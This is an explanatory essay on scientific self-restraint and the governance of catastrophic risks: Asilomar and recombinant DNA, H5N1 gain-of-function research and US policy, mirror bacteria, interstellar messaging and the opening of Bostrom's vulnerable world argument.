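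Nobody had been harmed. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that nobody had even done the experiments that worried the signatories. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Any one laboratory could have broken the moratorium, so by all keeping to it the scientists escaped the unilateralist's curse, at least for a few months.

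In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater, and to keep deferring the most hazardous experiments. Few outsiders took part. Sundaram counts a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist, and some journalists who could not report on the discussions until they were over. The agenda left out biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner concluded that the scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution, which excluded questions about the purpose of the research.

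People who admire Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves often forget the lawyers' part in it. Luis Campos, another historian, told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that it was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides, and that the scientists began to write guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability for laboratory leaks. Liability may be useless after an extinction, but the prospect of ordinary lawsuits helped to produce rules before any accident.

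In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar conclusions. The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH funding, though companies could follow them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

### Chargaff's objection

That same month Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped reveal the structure of DNA, attacked the plan in a letter to *Science*. He wrote that people can stop splitting the atom and stop using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". A bacterium that escapes and thrives will keep multiplying whatever people decide later. He was especially alarmed that researchers were using *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

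Chargaff thought the scientists had mistaken an ethical question for one about public health. He asked whether they had the right to place such a burden on people not yet born, a question that safer laboratories could not settle. He proposed that a body representing the whole American population license the research.

Australia's rabbits had already proved him right about that. But the point matters only if the organism can survive outside the laboratory and do harm, and he had little evidence that these bacteria could. Biologists had been growing the usual laboratory strain for decades, and later studies found that it did poorly in the human gut. Chargaff's reasoning was sound for any new organism that could spread and kill, but these bacteria probably couldn't.

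### The Cambridge review board

Nobody at Asilomar had represented the people who lived next to the laboratories. When Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA work, opponents on its faculty took their objections to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The city council held public hearings in June and July 1976, where eminent scientists contradicted one another. It then asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments while a board of residents looked into them.

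The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had eight members, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a physician and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. They spent months questioning experts from both sides, and at one session had them argue the case as if before a jury. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead on stricter conditions than NIH had set, including monitoring laboratory workers' health and giving the community a voice on safety committees. A month later the council put the board's main proposals into law for privately funded laboratories as well as those with federal grants.

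The board argued in its report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The board was close to Chargaff on who had the right to decide, but disagreed with him about the danger. The residents reached much the same practical conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, but this time people who would bear the risk had authorised it, after hearing from critics whom the scientists could otherwise have ignored.

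The review held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. It did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. One success in a university town is limited evidence that lay boards work elsewhere, but it contradicts the claim that ordinary people can't judge such questions.

But a city can consent to a risk only for its own residents. If a bacterium had spread in the way Chargaff feared, it would have reached Boston and eventually crossed the Atlantic, and nobody in Boston or overseas had a seat on the board. The arrangement suited a hazard to laboratory workers and their neighbours, which is the kind most of the evidence suggested.

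As that evidence accumulated, NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and then further, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. By then, bacteria were producing human insulin for people with diabetes. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the whole affair. Berg was less sure. Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, quotes him telling a television interviewer in March 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", though he added that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

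### Two papers on bird flu

The next halt came after the dangerous experiments had been done. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose flu most resembles ours. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether it could evolve to do so in nature. Critics feared that a laboratory version would spread among people first, through an accident or because someone copied the work.

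Both teams had papers ready to print. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. As in the case of *The Progressive*, the question was whether to publish technical information that others could misuse, but this time the panel could only advise and the editors would decide.

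In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt so that governments and the public could discuss the work. The following month a small meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mainly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

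Its members explained that the revised papers made the viruses look less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and that health officials might use the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also noted that officials had found no workable way to give the full details only to people who needed them. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the organisers had chosen speakers and an agenda that favoured publication. The journals printed the papers that spring and summer.

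The 60-day halt lasted a year. The flu researchers who had called it also decided when the public had discussed the matter enough. In January 2013 they declared that the halt had served its purpose, at least in countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not yet done so. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government released two documents of new policy on February 21, a month after the halt ended.

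Estimates of the danger differed widely. In 2014 two American public health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated from past laboratory accidents that each year of such research in one laboratory could kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people on average. Fouchier replied that a pandemic from his laboratory was likely less than once in 33 billion years. A figure that low is doubtful because a mistake in the argument is far more likely than the event itself, as with the safety reports on particle colliders. But the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is 700 times the bottom, so the range is mainly evidence of how little anyone knew about the risk.

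### From a funding pause to a ban

In the summer of 2014 workers at American government laboratories may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped funding new research that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. This is one form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and required an extra review before it would fund such work, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

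After the Covid-19 pandemic began in a city where laboratories had altered bat viruses with some American funding, the United States tightened its rules again. In May 2024 the White House announced that more kinds of experiment would need special review, though fewer kinds than under an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that he was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about the experiments it approved.

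President Trump replaced this approach in May 2025 with an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for it and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, also moved to suspend existing grants. Officials missed the order's deadline for a permanent policy by more than ten months.

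The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on July 20. It bans federal funding for any research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. A new board must review research that might fall under the ban. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years.

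These rules were not fully in force by late 2026. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance and gives universities until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Work that NIH had flagged as possibly dangerous was still on hold in late November, according to an update on *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's page for researchers. NIH has also drafted a replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. It held six regional listening sessions beforehand and considered more than 200 comments, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The public therefore had more opportunity to comment than in 1975, although NIH still makes the decision.

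### What private money may still pay for

The ban applies only to federally funded research. A company that takes no federal funds can still attempt the banned experiments. The U.S. government only "strongly" encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal money. A university that takes federal life-science funds must look for such research in all its laboratories and report it each year, even if a private donor pays for it, but the policy does not forbid the donor's project. Agencies may treat these reports as business secrets. Separate laws still require private laboratories to register if they hold certain listed pathogens. The ban also does not cover most research done purely on computers.

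According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous work would require new legislation. A group of officials is to explore the options. Reason (2025) similarly noted that only Congress could place the review in an independent body outside the departments that fund the research. The new board is called an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up. Its members are officials and specialists, with no seats for lay people. In 1977, by contrast, Cambridge put residents in charge and covered private laboratories.

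Scientists disagree about whether the ban goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, welcomed the ban. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges its opponents to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research, as opposed to ordinary genetics, helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine.

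Even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording too vague. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text supports him, since its opening rules out dangerous research "in any circumstance" but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits.

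A government that believes an experiment has little benefit can also justify banning it without an existential risk. One of the policy's examples of a significant negative consequence is a surge of hospital patients large enough to impair the health system. That is an ordinary risk, because a country can recover from it, yet the government chose a rule almost as strict as one it might choose for a risk of extinction.

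### Why mirror bacteria alarmed their would-be makers

Many of the molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed. The two versions are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and cannot be turned to match. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Molecules in the body recognise one another partly by shape, so a mirror version often fails to fit. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot use for energy.

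A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, and none could evolve from present life, because every part would have to switch at once. In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the National Science Foundation, a US funding agency. Building a mirror bacterium was among their favourites. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody thought it was cool. He recalled that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

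The warning came largely from outside this group. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist funded by a philanthropic foundation to study biological risks, began to worry about what would happen if such a microbe escaped. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked immunologists and ecologists, who could not reassure him either. A larger group, including people who had wanted to build mirror cells, then spent months trying to disprove the danger.

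They failed, and in December 2024 38 scientists published their conclusions with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe a chain of events that might make a mirror bacterium far worse than any natural germ:

1. The immune systems of people, animals and plants rely on shape to detect invaders and could largely miss it.
2. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. Normally the immune system kills them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.
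3. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep other bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack it, so it could persist and spread in soil and water.
4. It could then infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, again and again.

Other germs usually specialise in a few hosts, and those hosts have evolved defences against them. Mirror bacteria might face no such limits, which is why the scientists called the risk unprecedented. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems. A laboratory might build a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory, but people make mistakes, and someone else could remove the safeguard. Even a mirror bacterium with a narrow range of hosts might cause irreversible harm.

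The possible benefits looked small by comparison. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted controls on a few key components, but they wanted research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

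At Asilomar, scientists asked which precautions would make each experiment safe enough. Scientists who considered mirror bacteria concluded that no precautions would be enough, because the first escape might be irreversible. Chargaff had made the same argument about recombinant DNA, and it could apply to mirror bacteria.

### The case for carrying on

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, is the best-known dissenter. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for an urgent effort to reconcile the two sides. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and wants them clearly distinguished from mirror molecules, so that fear of the organisms does not block useful work on the molecules. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who once worked towards mirror cells, thinks they are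 less remote. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she said that she could list the steps needed to build one, none of which depends on a breakthrough that might never come. Her group still estimated that mirror cells were at least a decade away.

In practice they disagree most about mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala would stop before making them, because she thinks it would then be fairly easy to make a living mirror cell. Zhu thinks much more work would remain, and that mirror ribosomes could make drugs more efficiently than chemistry does.

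Others doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that it ranked at about "position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race. Some scientists point out that certain sugars on natural germs already occur in both forms, and that the immune system recognises both. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells.

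These reasons make the danger uncertain, but they don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that a mirror bacterium might not need special tools for infection if nothing in the body stopped it from growing. Experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules could settle part of the dispute at no risk to the world, but testing the complete organism would require creating it, which is the step whose safety is in dispute.

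Esvelt goes further than most of his co-authors and would pause the work, perhaps indefinitely. He says that losing the entire future of humanity is not worth "any small fraction of the economy". Taken literally, that standard would rule out a mirror drug with even a minute chance of contributing to disaster, which is the problem with weighing tiny probabilities of vast losses. The published recommendation does not depend on this standard, because even a modest chance of catastrophe is reason enough not to build the organism if chemists can get most of the benefits another way.

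### What institutions have decided about mirror life

By late 2026 many bodies had supported the recommendation, but few had the power to enforce it. In 2025 scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and many signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. An advisory committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make a mirror microbe was growing, BBC Science Focus reported.

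The American policy of July 2026 went further than a warning by denying federal money for the creation of mirror organisms, which its list of prohibited outcomes covers only in a footnote. It does not restrict privately funded work on mirror organisms or flu. The same month, the research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which urged American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties at once because both take so long. It treated countermeasures as a limited fallback.

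Nobody seems to be breaking the halt. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But some of them wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint "is not enough", because it would not stop a determined person with bad intentions once the technology was ready.

### When restraint holds and what it costs

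An opinion column, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, attributes the lasting halt to mirror-life research to five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no investors had money in the project, few enough people were involved to coordinate, no government had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. Recombinant DNA research met most of these conditions in 1974, before the biotechnology companies arrived, although its practitioners never agreed on the danger. In the bird flu case, the pioneers thought their research would save lives, and governments funded it as a defence against pandemics. The researchers paused their work for a year, then resumed it.

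If this is right, scientists can restrain themselves mainly when they have little reason not to. A voluntary halt is therefore most useful early, when it can give lawmakers time to act. The mirror-life scientists may have ten years before anyone can create such organisms. The Asilomar scientists acted within a year or two of the first experiments, and the flu researchers stopped only after they had made the viruses and submitted their papers.

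George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the mirror-life warning, doubts that bans work well. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), he argues that the limits on recombinant DNA and President George W. Bush's restrictions on funding for embryonic stem cell research backfired because start-ups took over the research with private money. Companies might have done so anyway once they saw a profit. But his objection applies directly to the American policy of 2026, which withdraws public funds and leaves private work legal. The most dangerous research could therefore move to private labs, where the public sees least of it.

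The charge against every halt is that it may delay good research for the sake of an imaginary danger. Suppose that a halt lasts T years and delays benefits worth B lives a year, and that it has a probability p of preventing a disaster that would kill H people. It saves lives on average when

pH > BT

The halt of 1974 lasted about seven months. If it delayed drugs that would have saved 10,000 people a year by that long, it led to nearly 6,000 deaths. A one in a thousand chance of preventing an epidemic that killed ten million would still have justified it, since the expected saving is 10,000 lives. These numbers are invented, and the halt covered only some experiments, so the true number of deaths was probably much lower. The guidelines that followed could have done more harm because they lasted for years, but NIH limited the harm by relaxing them as evidence came in. The fears proved exaggerated,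 but the scientists couldn't have known that when they stopped.

For mirror bacteria, T might be very long, but B is close to zero if the drugs can come from elsewhere. B rises if the halt spreads to mirror ribosomes, as Zhu fears. For bird flu, the two sides cannot agree even roughly on B, which is one reason American rules have changed so often since 2012.

The formula counts lives but does not consider consent. A halt also affects people who had no say in it, such as patients waiting for a drug. Scientists still have a stronger claim to halt a whole field than to resume it, because others can reverse a halt. Adamala and colleagues would accept mirror life if the evidence of safety became compelling, but they left open who should judge that evidence. American officials answer only to Americans, and the scientists answer mostly to each other. In 2016, Esvelt asked about another technology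 whether anyone has the right to run an experiment that would affect the whole world if it went wrong. No institution yet has the authority to decide that question for mirror bacteria.

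## Sending messages to other civilisations

Anyone with a powerful radio transmitter can try to contact beings on other planets, and scientists have not agreed to halt such attempts, unlike work on mirror bacteria. If such beings exist and can travel between stars, a reply could lead to subjugation by another species. It could also bring great benefits, or never come. Nobody can give even a rough probability for any of these outcomes.

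### From Arecibo to Luyten's Star

On November 16, 1974, the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico celebrated an upgrade to its 1,000-foot radio dish by sending a message into space. The astronomer Frank Drake had written it as 1,679 ones and zeros, which form a picture when arranged in a grid of 23 by 73. The picture includes a human figure, the solar system and the dish. According to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, Drake asked his colleagues what to say, but most of them had nothing to suggest, and a visiting congressman gave the go-ahead. Drake aimed at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, because it would be overhead during the ceremony.

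*What If We Succeed?* (Sullivan, 1979) reports that Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry". He feared that they would see the Earth as a place to colonise and exploit, and he wanted no more messages sent without international agreement. The daviddarling.info encyclopedia entry *opposition to CETI* (communication with extraterrestrial intelligence) quotes Drake's reply to Ryle that television and military radar had already revealed the Earth's presence, and that warlike civilisations destroy themselves before they learn to travel between stars. Drake had no evidence for the second claim, since nobody has observed another civilisation.

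People have sent at least two dozen more messages since then, including a Beatles song and an advertisement for Doritos. In the 2010s Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak, of the SETI Institute in California, proposed beaming powerful signals at nearby stars. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, normally involves only listening. The institute rejected the proposal, according to Gertz in *Reviewing METI*, so Vakoch founded his own organisation, METI International, to send messages. In October 2017 researchers used a radar near Tromsø, in Norway, to send a coded message three times to Luyten's Star, Universe Today reported. The star is just over 12 light years away, so an answer could arrive by about 2042. After the SETI Institute refused, the decision passed to another organisation, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

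Opponents had tried to prevent this. In February 2015 a group of scientists and others, including the science fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk, published a statement against sending messages without global consultation. They wrote that nobody can predict whether another civilisation would be benign or hostile, and that "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" must come first. They also wanted a worldwide consensus, according to The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*

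### The case for waiting

A sender can switch off a transmitter but cannot recall the signal, which travels at the speed of light. Chargaff made the same point about new forms of life. The sender also knows nothing about who might receive the signal. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute, compares sending messages to playing Russian roulette "without even knowing how many bullets are in the chamber". *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) recounts the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a much older civilisation might be able to harness all the energy of its star or cross huge distances almost instantly. People would have no defence against such a civilisation if it were hostile.

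In a joint statement, Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), Brin, Gertz and seven others suggest that an alien civilisation would be more likely to intervene because it saw humanity as a future threat than because it wanted the Earth's land or minerals. Engineers are already designing probes that could reach other stars.

The sender takes this risk on behalf of everyone. One signatory of the 2015 statement opposed transmission in a HuffPost article, partly because "Nobody elected us". The signatory had access to a telescope that could transmit, but did not think this gave any scientist the right to speak for the Earth, and wanted the United Nations General Assembly to set the rules. Gertz points out that medical researchers need an ethics board's approval for their experiments, whereas astronomers do not. Vakoch strengthens this comparison by defending messaging as an experiment, since everyone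 on Earth would then be a subject. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) quotes him as saying that messaging can test whether a deliberate signal brings a reply.

Most of these critics do not demand permanent silence. Brin wants a public debate, which he thinks half a billion people might watch. Gertz would have humanity listen for at least decades, and perhaps centuries, before anyone transmits.

### Whether it is too late to hide

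The commonest reply is Drake's, that other civilisations can already detect the Earth. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, estimated how far away a listener with a square kilometre of radio antennas could pick up various signals:

| Source | Greatest distance for detection (light years) |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones and television programmes | 0.03 |
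| Lone Signal, a project that sent messages from the public | 1.5 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 |
| American early-warning radar | 60,000 |
| Arecibo's radar, at its most detectable | 200,000 |

The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so this listener would never notice Lone Signal's messages. Lone Signal paid for the research, though the result was unfavourable to it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that messages weaker than the Earth's ordinary radio leakage add no significant risk and can continue. They do not reach a conclusion about messages that are easier to detect.

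Gertz and Brin think the leakage is too weak to matter. Gertz notes that a telescope like Arecibo could not decode television programmes from even the nearest stars. This is consistent with the table, because a carrier wave is a steady tone that reveals a transmitter but not the programme. Detecting that tone would be enough for a listener who only wanted to know whether the Earth had technology. Shostak adds that aliens may have better receivers than ours. He estimates that human instruments are between a hundred and a million times too insensitive to detect such leakage from 100 light years away, and that they improve about a hundredfold each century. At that rate, a civilisation one to three centuries ahead of us could detect the leakage from that distance.

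These figures make complete concealment unlikely, but they don't show that a deliberate message is harmless. The powerful radars send narrow beams, mostly for short periods, and may miss a given star. Aiming at that star and continuing to transmit makes detection there more likely.

The argument that aliens already know about the Earth also weakens the case for sending messages. If a message changes nothing, there is little point in sending it. Supporters can answer that other civilisations may know about humanity but be waiting for an invitation. The message would then change their behaviour, and the sender has no idea how.

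### The benefits of contact and the cost of silence

Supporters of messaging hope that an older civilisation might share its science, or that its history might help people avoid its mistakes. Even a bare reply would show that a technological society can survive long enough to be heard. If every civilisation only listens, none will hear anything. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* reports that Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio astronomer who sent several messages, feared that a species that never reached out could die of apathy and isolation.

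A ban would therefore impose a decision on everyone too, including people who would gladly take the risk. Shostak objects that limits on powerful transmissions could "hamstring every future generation". This is a strong objection to silencing radar and television, which have known uses. For example, astronomers use radar to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think radio is too valuable to give up over such an uncertain danger. Shostak's is a weaker objection to a ban on deliberate messages alone, because a later generation could lift the ban but could not take back a message.

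Waiting also does little harm when an exchange takes so long. A ten-year delay would lengthen an exchange with M13 by 0.02%. The same delay would matter more for Luyten's Star, since people who hoped to live to see an answer might miss it.

### What the history of conquest can show

In a 2010 documentary, Hawking said that a visit by aliens would be like Columbus's arrival in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". The comparison is so common that *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (Bilder 2020), an editorial for international lawyers, opens with it. A study for the early space programme by the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, noted that anthropologists knew of many confident societies that had fallen apart on meeting unfamiliar ones, while others had survived by changing their values and behaviour.

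History shows that a more powerful society can ruin a weaker one, sometimes without intending to, and that the weaker one rarely decides the terms of contact. It is a much poorer guide to what aliens would want or be able to do, partly because all the examples come from one species on one planet. Columbus needed only weeks to cross the Atlantic, as Sullivan points out, and the Spanish found gold, land and labour worth the voyage. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, thought it absurd that anyone would cross interstellar space for slaves or food, since a civilisation able to travel that far could make what it needed at home.

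The comparison is even weaker as an argument against sending messages. Native Americans had not signalled to Spain, and Columbus came anyway. His voyage is evidence about what may happen after a stronger society arrives, but not about whether a signal makes it come.

The Centauri Dreams statement argues that human altruism seldom extends to other animals, and that people have not been very altruistic toward dolphins, whales or chimpanzees. This comparison is closer to subjugation by another species. Chimpanzees now depend on human decisions they cannot influence, which shows that a gap in ability can leave one species in another's power without a war. The comparison does not show how often such a gap leads to cruelty, or whether signalling adds to the risk, because the animals did not signal to anyone either.

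Some people feared dependence more than invasion. The biologist George Wald was horrified by the idea that humanity might attach itself to a more advanced civilisation "as by an umbilical cord". This could happen by radio alone. People could still turn off the receiver, so their dependence would be subjugation only if they had become unable to live without the messages.

### The astronautical principles

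The closest thing to an international rule is a set of principles on what scientists should do after detecting a signal. The International Academy of Astronautics, a learned society based in Paris, adopted them in 1989 and revised them in 2010 and 2026. Its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated June 1, says that scientists who confirm a detection should take part in consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and that "no reply should be sent" pending the outcome. The academy left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement.

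A footnote to the principles excludes messages sent before any detection. Someone could therefore repeat the Luyten's Star transmission without departing from the principles, but should not answer a confirmed signal from the same star. The HuffPost writer found a similar gap in the earlier rules hard to justify. A stricter rule for replies makes some sense, because after a detection the sender would know that a civilisation had existed there and might still be listening. But a sender who knows nothing about the receiver has at least as much reason to be careful.

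The gap reflects a long disagreement. The academy's SETI committee drafted principles on sending messages in 1995, and in 2000 the academy proposed to the United Nations that such decisions be made internationally. According to the Centauri Dreams statement, the UN "noted the report and filed it". An attempt to agree on consultation before powerful transmissions also failed, because scientists disagreed about whether to send messages at all.

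Even the rule on replies binds nobody. The academy cannot make law, and *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the principles have no legal standing to forbid anything. Nobody signs them either, so a company that wants to advertise to other civilisations has made no promise to follow them. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), the drafting group considered asking organisations to sign but preferred to treat the document as the shared responsibility of the whole field. The group invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 responses to the main questionnaire.

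Gertz wants governments to use regulations, national laws and treaties to forbid deliberate signals to other stars that are more powerful than a television broadcast. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on all transmissions, but a power limit would be easier to enforce because it would exempt weak transmitters. It would also allow many of the messages they consider harmless. Enforcement is getting harder, though, because many institutions, businesses and individuals can now afford the equipment, as Shuch (2015) reports in *Who Speaks for Earth?*

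### Whether an unknown risk justifies a veto

Haqq-Misra and colleagues write the probability that another civilisation detects a signal as

p = (V/G) × N × f

Here V is the volume of space in which a listener could detect the signal, G is the volume of the galaxy, N is the number of civilisations in it, and f is the fraction of them with suitable telescopes. People control only V. Published estimates of N range from 1, meaning humanity is alone, to 10,000 or more, and nobody has any data on f.

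Whether detection would be good or bad on average depends on a separate sum,

(chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose that nine civilisations in ten would help humanity and one in ten would harm it. If the harm is five times as large as the benefit, the expected value of contact is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which favours contact. If the harm is 20 times as large, the expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. No observation so far shows which figures to use. Physicists at Brookhaven could at least use cosmic rays to argue about an upper limit on the risk from their collider.

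The HuffPost writer contrasts sending messages to aliens with diverting a hypothetical asteroid that would otherwise start fires and kill a million people. Diverting it carries a 1% chance of destroying all life. With about 7.3 billion people alive in 2015, that chance amounts to 73 million expected deaths, so it is better not to divert it. The writer thinks nobody can do such a calculation for messages to aliens.

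Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, argues that this ignorance counts against a moratorium. He claims, following the astronomer Alan Penny, that only the discovery of another civilisation could show whether contact is dangerous. If so, a moratorium that lasts until people know more might never end. His formal proof that the question is undecidable fails. It converts the question into a problem that no computer program can solve, but an easy question can be converted into such a problem too. His informal argument is better but goes too far, because telescopes could find or rule out signs of technology around nearby stars. That would change estimates of N even if it revealed nothing about anyone's intentions. A moratorium could also have a fixed end date.

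He suggests assuming that contact has an average value of zero and letting both listening and messaging continue until one succeeds. But zero is also an estimate. Using it means treating an event that would change nothing as equal to an even gamble between a golden age and extinction, though many people would accept the first and refuse the second.

Ignorance of the consequences alone can't justify a veto, because the same argument would apply to almost any new activity. The case for stopping deliberate messages is stronger because waiting does little harm and keeps open the choice of whether to send them. This supports a temporary halt with a review date, but not a permanent ban, which would eventually give up any benefits contact might bring.

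Someone would still have to decide when the halt ends. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each had the 16% chance of wrongly objecting used in the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, even a good message would almost never be sent. A majority vote would avoid both this problem and the curse, but it would not average out errors as it usually does, because the voters would have almost no evidence to judge. Shostak asks what standard such a body would apply.

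The lack of evidence also weakens experts' claim to decide. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, told Cooper that he did not think scientists were better placed than anyone else to choose what to do after a discovery. A vote could still give the decision legitimacy, at least among the people who took part. Many of them might live to see a reply from Luyten's Star, but none would live long enough to see one from M13.

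## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance

Votes and moratoriums restrain only people who are willing to obey them, so they would not stop someone who wanted to cause a disaster and could do it alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argues that if many people had that ability, governments would need to watch everyone on Earth all the time for civilisation to survive, and a global authority would need the power to overrule any state. Critics reply that such a system could become a permanent tyranny.

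### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot un-invent a technology, so they cannot put a ball back. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

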